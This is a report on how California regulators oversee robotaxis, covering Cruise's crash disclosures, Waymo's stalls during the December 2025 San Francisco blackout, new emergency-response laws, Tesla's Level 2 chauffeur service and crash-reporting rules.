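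By the evening of 3 October, NHTSA and the city knew or could see that the car had dragged the woman, but neither could suspend a permit. The DMV, which had that power, did not receive the full video for another ten days. Cruise's engineers had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they could correct the software. Two senior executives decided against it, and the cars kept driving in San Francisco for three more weeks.

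The separate channels explain only part of that delay. The DMV had the full video on 13 October and took 11 more days to suspend the permits. A single regulator might have been just as slow once it had the evidence.

A single regulator might also have taken longer to get the evidence. If the DMV had been the only agency involved, it would have known about the crash only from one meeting, where the video connection was faulty and Cruise did not volunteer the most important fact. The DMV found out because another agency had seen more. Quinn Emanuel treats Cruise's disclosure to NHTSA as a sign of good faith, reasoning that the company would hardly have given NHTSA the full video while trying to hide it from the DMV. That is a fair argument against an organised cover-up, but one would also expect such uneven disclosure from a disorganised company whose employees said nothing unless asked.

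Having several agencies probably made the omission harder to maintain, even though all of them relied on Cruise's video. But the discovery seems to have depended on an informal conversation. None of the agencies cited a rule that required NHTSA or the city to share what they had with the DMV. If NHTSA had forwarded the file the afternoon it arrived, the DMV could have seen the dragging that same day.

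Two later measures moved in this direction. The DMV demanded copies of everything Cruise had given NHTSA for its investigation before it would consider restoring the company's permits. In the CPUC settlement, Cruise agreed to report its California collisions to both the commission and NHTSA. Both measures applied only to Cruise, which never resumed paid rides in the state.

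## Who can act when robotaxis block streets and emergency crews?

When a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine, the crew needs it moved, but the company controls the car and the state controls the permits. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped more than 1,500 times, and the city could do little except call the company. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. State law will not require them to send anyone to the scene until July 2028.

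### Why a stopped car is a hard case

When a driving system can't determine what to do, stopping is usually the right response. The passengers are unhurt, the car has hit nothing, and the DMV's rules call for a failing system to come to a stable stop. Any harm from the stop falls on people elsewhere, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance or, as San Diego's transit agency warned, passengers on a trolley.

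None of the agencies' tests fits this harm well. No federal vehicle standard covers it, so NHTSA would have to argue that the stopping is a safety defect. The CPUC reviews a company's plan for its own riders. The DMV's test comes closest because it includes an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", which could describe an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi. But doctors can rarely prove how a delay of a few minutes affected a patient.

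San Francisco Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the CPUC in August 2023, when driverless fleets were still small, that robotaxis had interfered with her crews 55 times that year, nearly twice a week. That January, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority had asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to charge for rides throughout the city. According to the California State Assembly, the authority cited emergency calls about cars that blocked lanes for a few minutes to hours. Many had stopped at intersections, on streets with buses or bicycle routes, or on the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen.

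The authority believed, plausibly, that the public reported only a fraction of the stops, since most reports came late at night, when few people were around to see them. The reported stops may have been concentrated on busy streets partly because the companies chose to drive there. Neither set of complaints includes a comparison with human drivers, who also block fire engines. However, a firefighter can tell a human driver to move, while a driverless car may stay put until somebody reaches the company.

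The problem has since appeared elsewhere. In August 2025, a driverless car was stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a Highway Patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). In Austin, Texas, a bystander filmed a Waymo blocking an ambulance after a gunman killed three people outside a bar (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*).

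### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power from PG&E, the regional utility, and the traffic lights went dark. The city advised residents to stay home. Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, explained what happened to the company's cars at a 9 January hearing, recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026).

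Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo had added this precaution early in its service, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday the cars crossed thousands of dark intersections, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

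Each request was sensible by itself. But as at the freeway closures, the cars all had the same difficulty because they shared software, and here they also depended on the same pool of people.

Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

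Cortese's office later wrote that about 1,500 vehicles had stalled, but that is the number of stops. Waymo had only a little over 1,200 cars in the area nine months later, so some must have stopped more than once. Accounts also differ on how the night ended. The State Assembly's paper says that the cars finished their trips and returned to their depot, while Conklin writes that people had to move more than 60 of them, and that first responders did so twice. The paper's account is probably oversimplified, since Stoddard acknowledged that some riders' trips could not be completed.

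It is less clear how much the stops delayed emergency crews. Waymo told the CPUC that it knew of a few cases in which a first responder had taken a stopped car out of automated mode, and of some short stops in front of emergency vehicles. San Francisco was still collecting evidence from its crews. None of these accounts attributes a death or injury to the stopped cars.

Mark Gruberg, of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, told the commission that the blackout might be a "dress rehearsal" for an earthquake. Gruberg doubted that any company could keep enough remote staff for an emergency nobody expects. Taxi drivers compete with Waymo, but the point is a good one, because a company that hires for an ordinary day will be short of people when its whole fleet needs help.

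### What each body could do

| Body | On the night | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Call Waymo, direct traffic around the cars and move a few by hand | Collected evidence and planned a public hearing |
| DMV | Suspend Waymo's permit, but not order a smaller restriction | Obtained information from Waymo; gained the power to restrict permits in April 2026 |
| CPUC | Suspend Waymo's authority to carry passengers | Obtained information, questioned Waymo in public and, in May, asked how it protects riders in major disruptions |
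| NHTSA | Nothing immediate; it could only begin a defect inquiry | Warned robotaxi companies in July 2026 about blocking first responders |

Suspending Waymo's permit would not have cleared the intersections, because the cars would still have had to be moved and only Waymo could move hundreds of them quickly. The DMV's newer power to shrink a fleet would have helped more before the blackout than during it, because fewer cars would have sent fewer requests to the remote staff.

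The CPUC also regulates PG&E, an unusual position that let it examine both the power failure and Waymo's response. It could consider, for example, whether the utility should warn fleet operators when an outage spreads. Its January hearing was part of a rulemaking on robotaxis, so the questions went to Waymo and its competitors.

The administrative law judge, Robert Mason, asked Waymo how many cars had stopped. Stoddard said that the company did not have the number available that day and that it was a trade secret. Stoddard argued that anyone who combined the number with a map of the dark traffic lights could work out how heavily Waymo used its fleet. Waymo had given preliminary information to CPUC staff and the DMV in confidence. Mason replied that the commission had not yet ruled on such claims.

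Waymo's argument for secrecy is weak when applied to a single day's total, which doesn't show where the cars stopped or how many were carrying passengers. Withholding the total also meant that San Francisco had to prepare for the next emergency without being sure of the scale of this one. In June, the State Assembly published the number of stops.

Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals with less help from remote staff. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at some intersections. Software updates are not on the DMV's list of changes that need its prior approval, so Waymo apparently did not need approval for this one.

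NHTSA issued its warning more than six months after the blackout. It called for changes by the end of July, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). If a company ignores such a warning, the agency still has to pursue the matter as a defect.

### The emergency line and orders to leave an area

California already had a law covering some of these problems when the power went out, but most of it had not taken effect. The California Legislature passed *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, and the governor signed it in September 2024. Its main duties began on 1 July 2026.

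The first is a free telephone line for emergency officials, which a company must staff whenever its driverless cars are on the road. A person who can see what the fleet is doing must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilize a car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. Each car also needs a voice link to the remote staff, with the same 30-second limit. If the car has manual controls, police and firefighters must have access to them in an emergency and receive training from the company.

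The DMV's April 2026 announcement listed the 30-second limit among its new regulations, but the legislature had already set that limit in AB 1777. The DMV added a requirement that companies applying to deploy or to change their permits certify that they meet the limit. Under the act, the DMV may not approve an expansion without that certification.

The limit would have prevented the 53-minute hold, but it would not have ensured that anyone moved the car. On the night of the blackout, a dispatcher might have reached somebody in 30 seconds and learned that the car was waiting in a queue with many others. Conklin points out that companies had no duty to provide help at the scene, and AB 1777 did not create one.

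The act's second tool is the emergency geofencing message, which a dispatcher, police officer or firefighter sends to tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The official specifies the area and how long the order should last. An agency that wants to use these messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to explain how to send them. An agency that waits until an emergency to do this may therefore get the instructions too late.

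The California DMV announced that cars inside the area must leave and that no others may enter, but the rule itself requires only that the company "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of a message. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the agency chose those words after commenters objected that its draft went further than the statute. A company could therefore meet the two-minute requirement while a stalled car stayed where it was. The DMV says it may restrict or suspend a permit if cars violate an order, depending on the circumstances.

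An order works best while the cars can still drive. In the blackout, an early order could have kept more cars out of the dark part of the city, but it would have done less for those already waiting for a remote assistant.

### How a police notice reaches the DMV

AB 1777 also gave police a way to report traffic violations by cars with no driver to ticket. In September 2025 an officer in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a driverless Waymo, and the police department had to contact the company instead, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025). Since 1 July 2026 the officer has been able to write a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets out the steps after a traffic stop:

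1. The officer records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate, and confirms that the automated system was engaged.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers. If an employee of the company has come to the scene, the officer may hand it over in person.
3. The company sends the notice or information about the incident to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer has marked the notice for priority review because of a danger to others, the limit is 24 hours.
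4. The DMV may ask for more evidence, including video, sensor data and the car's steering and braking commands.

The third step is the weakest because the DMV depends on the company to report its own violation. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice after a traffic stop, and the State Assembly found no clear way for them to check that the DMV received it. When an officer issues a notice without stopping the car, the officer must send copies to both the DMV and the company. Extending that requirement to traffic stops would remove the DMV's dependence on the company with little extra work.

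The deadline is also loose. AB 1777 allowed 72 hours from when the officer issued the notice, unless the DMV chose a different period. The DMV's rule instead counts from when the company receives the notice, and it does not explain when a company has received a notice left in an empty car. In practice, the company's remote staff will usually know about the stop at once.

A human driver pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations, but neither the act nor the DMV's rules specify a fine for a notice or a number of notices that would put a permit at risk. The missing threshold probably matters more, because an ordinary traffic fine would mean little to a company of Waymo's size. If ten notices for the same mistake automatically led to a DMV review, the company would have a stronger reason to correct the mistake after the third.

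Even a better notice would do little when many robotaxis block streets at once. To issue one, an officer must observe a violation, and a car that waits too long at a dark traffic signal may not have committed any. On a night with 1,593 stops, police also have more urgent work than writing notices.

### The fines for blocking emergency crews

In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor called for fines on robotaxi companies whose cars interfere with emergency work, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The state acted first, with penalties for companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported on 3 October in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*.

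SB 1246 lets cities and counties sue for penalties from 1 July 2028. They can seek up to $10,000 for each obstructing car and up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or warn of a fleetwide failure. No agency adopted these penalties or will impose them.

The 30 minutes begin when an official asks for a technician, which may be well after the car stops. A fire crew that spends 20 minutes working with the remote staff before asking could wait 50 minutes in total before the larger penalty applies. That penalty might not have applied to the car near the Redwood City grass fire, since the officer moved it in about half an hour.

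The penalties are modest for a large fleet. If 60 of the cars that people had to move during the blackout had each blocked emergency work long enough to incur a penalty, the maximum total would have been $600,000, or about $12 for each ride Waymo gave in California on an average day in September 2026. The duty to send technicians may therefore have more effect than the penalties, especially since the DMV must set guidelines for how quickly technicians should arrive.

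The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance (2026) criticised an earlier version of the bill for accepting outside contractors only if they employed at least 50 technicians. A small towing firm near the stalled car might reach it sooner. The final act also accepts contractors that use towing firms already working with the police or road authorities. The committee also feared that companies would flood dispatchers with warnings about minor faults. The final act requires a warning only when a failure affects, or is likely to affect, a "substantial number" of a company's cars in one local area.

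According to the committee, city attorneys could already prosecute passenger carriers for violations connected with carrying passengers, some of which were misdemeanours with fines of $1,000 to $5,000. But Waymo's cars drive almost half of their California miles with nobody inside, and an empty car might fall outside that law even if it blocks a fire engine. SB 1246 applies whether or not anyone is riding.

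The act also addresses the shortage of remote help that caused the trouble in December 2025. Companies will have to maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of cars they expect to need help at once, and enough staff to respond immediately. The staffing duty has an exception for mobile network failures outside the company's control, which a major earthquake could easily cause.

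## How did Tesla sell rides without an autonomous-vehicle permit?

Tesla was also carrying passengers in California on the day of the San Francisco blackout, and Tesla (2026) told the CPUC in January that it had completed every ride without interruption. Each car had a person in the driver's seat who could take over from the software. Tesla classes that software as Level 2, meaning the person must supervise it at all times. California therefore treats the service as a chauffeur business, which needs the same permit as a limousine company but no autonomous-vehicle permit.

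### How the definition works

The Vehicle Code defines an autonomous vehicle by what its technology can do, regardless of whether someone is in the driver's seat. It excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", a passage that Tesla (2026) quoted to the CPUC in February. A Waymo car with a safety driver is still an autonomous vehicle, because its software could do the driving alone. A Tesla with a driver who also spends much of the trip watching the software is legally an ordinary car.

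The CPUC follows the DMV's classification because its autonomous-vehicle authorisations depend on a DMV autonomous-vehicle permit, which a Level 2 car cannot get. According to its 2025 *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules*, the CPUC's general rules for passenger carriers do not prohibit driver assistance or specify how drivers should use it.

Tesla obtained its charter-party carrier permit in March 2025. Teslarati reported that the permit allowed Tesla to run a chauffeur fleet and transport employees on prearranged trips. While the application was pending, the CPUC told Reuters that it would not let Tesla offer the public autonomous rides "in any capacity", according to The Sun Malaysia. Tesla began its Bay Area service that July. Tesla (2025) told the commission that it had given more than 40,000 rides by the end of October, and that its drivers had used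 Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at some point in almost all of them.

The rides did not count as autonomous driving. Tesla reported zero miles of autonomous testing in California for 2025, according to Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026).

The classification also determines whether Tesla can charge for rides. Its only DMV autonomous-vehicle permit is for testing with a safety driver, which would qualify it for the CPUC's Drivered Pilot, where rides must be free. Because its system is classified as Level 2, Tesla can charge fares for rides with a person in the driver's seat.

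### What Waymo owes and Tesla does not

| Requirement | Waymo | Tesla's Bay Area service |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC charter-party carrier permit | Yes | Yes |
| DMV deployment permit, with a defined operational design domain | Yes | No |
| CPUC authorisation for autonomous service | Yes | No |
| Passenger Safety Plan | Yes | No |
| Plan for notifying passengers and getting their consent | Yes | No, though Tesla notifies riders when they sign up |
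| DMV and CPUC approval before autonomous service expands to a new area | Yes | No |
| Quarterly trip data for the CPUC | Yes | No |
| DMV reports on collisions, system failures and immobilizations | Yes | No |
| Federal crash reports | Yes | Yes, for more serious crashes |

The quarterly data include where cars travelled, how far they drove, how long they idled and each time a car was stuck for more than two minutes or needed remote help, according to Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’*. The CPUC publishes much of the data.

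Some of Waymo's duties make sense only when there is no driver. A passenger in a Tesla can ask the person in front for help, so Tesla has less need for a plan explaining how to reach the company. It is fairer to compare Tesla with a company in the CPUC's Drivered Deployment programme, which must file the quarterly data even though it has a safety driver in each car.

Waymo asked the CPUC to require the same quarterly reports from carriers that use Level 2 systems. Tesla (2025) objected that this would produce "voluminous data of little value" and could discourage carriers from using technology that saves lives. It also argued that the commission could request data about a particular trip, and that NHTSA already collects reports of Level 2 crashes involving deaths, hospital treatment, airbag deployment or vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

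Tesla is right that Waymo's proposal is broad. Many ordinary cars have Level 2 features, so an Uber driver with a recent Toyota might have to file reports designed for a robotaxi fleet. The CPUC could limit the reporting duty to companies that, like Tesla, build the software, train the drivers, sell the rides and use the system on nearly every trip. Requesting data about individual trips is a poor substitute, because the commission has to know that something happened before it can ask.

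Tesla also argued that such a rule would exceed the CPUC's authority over autonomous vehicles. This argument is less convincing, because the CPUC's power to supervise charter-party carriers does not depend on whether a person or software drives the car.

### "Robotaxi" in public, Level 2 in the filings

Tesla called its Bay Area service a "robotaxi", according to *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*, a February 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had also said for more than a year that driverless service in California was only months away, pending state regulators' approval.

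California's DMV told Reuters that Tesla had not sought any permit beyond the one for testing with a safety driver. CBT News reported that Tesla had logged 562 autonomous test miles in the state since 2016, and none since 2019. A company now needs 50,000 test miles before it can apply to test without a driver.

Tesla described the service much more modestly to the CPUC. In January 2026 it wrote that it "does not currently possess the requisite permits to operate autonomous rideshare vehicles". In February it argued that Level 2 cars should stay outside the commission's autonomous-vehicle programmes. It supported telling riders in advance that a driver might use Level 2 technology. But it opposed Waymo's proposal to require riders' consent before each trip, arguing that the driver must be free to decide when to use the system. Consent at booking need not limit that freedom, because the driver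 could still turn the system off at any time.

Waymo, a Tesla competitor, also wanted to stop carriers from calling Level 2 services "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla responded that a CPUC rule would be redundant because California already prohibits misleading advertising and the DMV can enforce that prohibition. Electrek described the response more broadly, as a defence of Tesla's right to use those words.

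In March 2026, Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director for consumer policy, transportation and enforcement, gave the agency's view on a podcast. When the host mentioned taking a paid Tesla "robotaxi" ride, Tsen replied that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" and compared its permit to a limousine company's. Tsen added that the person in the driver's seat "is the driver. That is not a safety driver."

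In its January filing, Tesla had used the term "safety driver", which means someone who backs up a system meant to drive by itself. Tsen was instead describing someone driving with the help of a tool. On that view, if a Tesla runs a red light, the human driver has committed the violation, and police can write an ordinary ticket.

Tesla must still follow the CPUC's rules for carriers and report serious crashes to NHTSA, so Electrek's conclusion that the service operates with "no oversight" goes too far. By October 2025, Tesla had sent NHTSA three reports about the service's cars. In one case a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path, and in the other two another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind. However, the public lacks the routine record of trips and stoppages that it has for Waymo.

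### The DMV's case over "Autopilot"

The DMV did act against Tesla for exaggerating what its cars could do, but that case concerned car sales, not rides. From May 2021, Tesla advertised features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Its website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

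An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, the month Tesla's ride service began. The judge found that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot".

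Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had done enough to avoid any suspension.

In its February comments, which the CPUC received that same day, Tesla cited the DMV's enforcement power as a reason for the commission not to regulate service names, without mentioning that the DMV had just used that power against the company. The case partly supports Tesla's argument, since existing law did force a change. But the change came almost five years after the advertisements began, and the case did not settle whether a carrier may call a chauffeured ride a "robotaxi". A CPUC rule on service names could settle that before a company starts selling rides.

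### How much protection does a supervising driver give?

Lighter rules for Level 2 make sense because a human driver can correct the software, talk to a police officer and move a stalled car without waiting for a remote assistant. Tesla credited its software's training for the trouble-free rides during the blackout, but also noted that its drivers could override the system. Waymo's driverless cars lacked that safeguard. The comparison is limited because Tesla gave only a few hundred rides a day in California in 2025 and had far fewer cars that could get stuck.

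Tesla's drivers are also better prepared than most private owners who use the same system. They complete classroom and road training, and Tesla audits their driving afterwards. The software warns drivers who seem inattentive. If they do not respond sufficiently, it switches off for the rest of the drive.

These precautions exist because a driver's attention can lapse. Staying attentive gets harder as the software improves, because the driver has less to do and gets bored. A Level 2 system could therefore become nearly capable of driving alone while its driver became less attentive, and the state would apply the same rules until the company reclassified it.

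The CPUC has asked whether to limit the hours of drivers using Level 3 systems to prevent fatigue. It did not include that question in its list for Level 2, although Level 2 drivers, unlike Level 3 drivers, must watch the road continuously.

Tesla also cites its safety record, claiming that drivers are seven times less likely to have an accident with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. That figure comes from Tesla's own safety report on its customers' cars, so it is weak evidence about the safety of paid rides in the Bay Area. The reports Waymo proposed would provide better evidence.

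### Do riders know what they are getting?

At the January 2026 hearing, Judge Mason said that Level 2 services "might give rise to some public confusion" because of how companies market them. Tesla's representative replied that the CPUC's separate rules for the two kinds of service made the distinction clear enough to consumers (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). But few passengers are likely to know which rules apply to their ride.

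Customers must accept the terms in Tesla's app before they can book, and Tesla says it alerts them that a Level 2 system will be used. It also says its drivers should drive manually if a rider asks at the start of the ride. But a notice at sign-up is easy to forget, especially when the service is called a robotaxi. A rider who believes that the car drives itself may not object when the driver looks at a phone, and may wrongly assume that the state has reviewed the software as it reviewed Waymo's.

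### Who decides that a system is Level 2?

In practice, the company classifies its own system first. If it chooses Level 2, it does not apply for a DMV deployment permit, so the DMV has no application in which to check the claim. The state can still disagree, because the legal test is what the technology can do. In the marketing case, the DMV stated that cars with the advertised features could not operate as autonomous vehicles. This supports Tesla's classification, but the case concerned advertising and did not examine the software in Tesla's ride service.

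The DMV would find the classification harder to judge if a company kept a driver in the car to avoid the permit rules. Tesla has run what it calls an "autonomous rideshare service" in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, and some of its Bay Area staff support those cars remotely. Tesla did not explain in its February filing how the Austin software differs from the version its California drivers supervise. If the two versions are similar, the California driver may be there partly for legal reasons. But Tesla may also have good reason to think its system is not ready to drive alone in San Francisco, in which case Level 2 is the honest description and the driver is essential.

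Without making Tesla apply for a robotaxi permit, the state could require any carrier that uses a Level 2 system on most of its trips to report how often drivers have to intervene. Frequent interventions would confirm that the driver is needed. If they became very rare, the DMV would have a reason to ask whether the system still belonged at Level 2 and whether the drivers were still paying attention.

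### Tesla's position in late 2026

In early December Tesla was still not on the CPUC's list of autonomous carriers, according to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance. The article is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the DMV's November list, which showed no deployment permit for Tesla. According to the article, Tesla has also had permission to serve San José's airport since October 2025. The CPUC's December decision to open airports to robotaxis therefore changed little for Tesla, whose chauffeured cars were already there.

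The CPUC has not yet decided what to require of carriers that use Level 2 systems. When it opened its rulemaking in August 2025, it asked whether carriers should train drivers, inform passengers, get their consent or buy extra insurance. Baker's proposal of September 2026 resolved none of these questions, and the commission planned to address children riding alone in its next decision. A 2025 draft of SB 572, a bill in the California Legislature, proposed requiring manufacturers to report crashes involving their Level 2 systems.

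Other states have allowed Tesla to do more. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved Tesla's application to carry paying passengers in up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles around Las Vegas during the first year of its permit. Waymo's limit there is 1,000.

*Tesla's Cybercab hits the road* (Yu, 2026) reports that by September Tesla had also put its Cybercab, a car built for robotaxi service, on public streets. Tesla designed the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals. A person in such a car could not take over the driving, so Tesla could not run it in California as a Level 2 chauffeur service and would need the same DMV and CPUC permits as Waymo.

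## What do official records show about robotaxi safety, and what do they miss?

Waymo and an outside research institute have both found that Waymo's cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers do. They could make this comparison because federal rules require robotaxi companies to report collisions. No rule produces an equally complete record of cars that block a street or drive into roadworks without hitting anything. Yet such failures led to the freeway ban of November 2026 and the state's new penalties for stranded cars.

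### Who has to report what

| Record | Who must report | What triggers a report | When it is due | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash reports | Makers and operators of automated driving systems; makers of Level 2 systems | A crash on a public road with the system on at any time from 30 seconds beforehand | Five days for serious crashes; the middle of the next month for lesser robotaxi crashes | Most of the form, but companies may ask to withhold the written description |
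| DMV reports before April 2026 | Companies with testing permits | Crashes, and safety drivers taking over | Yearly for takeovers | Yearly takeover reports |
| DMV reports since April 2026 | Companies with testing or deployment permits | Crashes, immobilizations, system failures and miles driven; hard braking in testing only | Monthly or quarterly for system failures, in the December 2025 draft | Unclear for the new reports |
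| CPUC trip and incident data | Carriers in its autonomous-vehicle programmes | Every trip, and each collision, citation, complaint or stoppage | Quarterly; within one day for collisions, under the 2024 rule | Quarterly reports, with some data withheld |
| City emergency and transit logs | No company | A call to 911, or a report from a fire crew or bus operator | No deadline | Varies by city |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the federal rules for reporting crashes. A robotaxi company has five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report lesser crashes the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must report only if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Late or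 untruthful reporting can cost the company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

This version took effect in June 2025 and is looser than the previous one. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Under the new five-day deadline, Cruise could have waited until 7 October 2023 to file its first report on the woman its car dragged on 2 October.

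Companies also no longer have to report minor scrapes that other drivers cause, or crashes that another company has already reported, as FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) explains. This makes the data easier to use, but it also means a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer. The three-year order will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

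### Why the DMV dropped disengagement reports

For more than a decade, companies testing autonomous vehicles told the DMV each year how often a safety driver had taken over because of a technical failure or some other concern. The DMV calls this a disengagement. It rightly warned against using the numbers to compare companies, since a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a company that tests on quiet roads will record fewer takeovers than one that tests downtown.

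Fleets with a deployment permit did not have to file these reports, and a driverless car has no safety driver to take over. The reports therefore covered a shrinking share of robotaxi driving. By the summer of 2026, Waymo was driving more miles in California each month than all the companies with testing permits had logged in the year to November 2025.

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) said that new measures would give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events". Companies now report immobilizations, which the DMV had heard about only from social media and the news. They also report system failures, malfunctions that prevent the software from driving reliably. Under the December 2025 draft regulations, companies would report these failures monthly during driverless testing and quarterly after deployment, according to Transport Topics' *California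 Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

The DMV added hard braking to its reporting requirements because a robotaxi that brakes unnecessarily risks being hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes in the DMV's reports from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The speed limit must also be 35 miles per hour or higher, which excludes many city streets. Companies have to report hard braking only for test vehicles, so the DMV doesn't receive these figures for the cars that carry paying passengers.

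Cruise said in 2023 that deployed fleets did not have to send crash reports to the DMV. The Assembly's paper supports that view, although it adds that companies sent crash data anyway. The new rules also require every permit holder to report crashes to the DMV in the federal format, even if the federal order ends.

### What the CPUC and the cities know

The CPUC receives the most detailed record of everyday service. Until 2024, companies gave it quarterly totals of collisions, citations and complaints, so its staff could not tell whether the problems clustered at one junction or time of night. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires a separate entry for each incident, with its time, coordinates, the car involved and any money the company paid. The commission hoped these details would provide "leading indicators" of trouble before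 a serious accident. Companies in the free pilot programmes must submit the same data once they give more than 300 rides in a quarter.

The decision also set a one-day deadline for reporting collisions to both the CPUC and NHTSA, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. It introduced the reports on stuck cars, which the CPUC calls "stoppage events".

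Companies can ask the CPUC to keep parts of this data confidential. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* calculates that Waymo had 7.1 collisions and 13 complaints per 100,000 completed trips in the last quarter of 2025, but notes that the data on severe injuries and deaths is heavily redacted.

The CPUC leaves driving safety to the DMV but has the more complete record of how often robotaxis get stuck. The DMV can ask companies for information, but it would not see the same pattern in its own routine reports.

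Cities have to combine incomplete sources to learn how robotaxis affect their streets. In 2023 San Francisco told the CPUC that state reporting left "large gaps in both regulator and public understanding" of what driverless cars were doing there. After the December 2025 blackout, the city's agencies told the CPUC in a filing that their own records "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of how the cars had affected emergency crews. They had reports of three cases in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. Otherwise, they relied on Waymo's stoppage data, dispatchers' accounts of long waits, and press and social media reports.

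### Why 927 crashes is not a crash rate

Autonomous-vehicle companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the year before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious, and two deaths. These numbers cover every company and state and include crashes that somebody else caused.

The raw files also contain duplicates. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 separate crashes by removing repeats and cases such as collisions in car parks.

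Even an accurate crash count means little without the number of miles driven. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes in 2023 that were probably serious enough to report to the police, and 47 in 2024. But mileage more than quadrupled, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies do not, and no federal rule requires them to, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. The California DMV's new mileage reports should allow at least the department to calculate them for the state.

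### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies report tiny scrapes that human drivers never mention, so they read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined across all companies met or might have met that standard. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police records for human drivers in the same urban areas.

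Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more than five times as many miles. It uses local police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The method comes from peer-reviewed research by Waymo's staff, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

| Study | Waymo's driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
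|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–24 | Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60–75%) |
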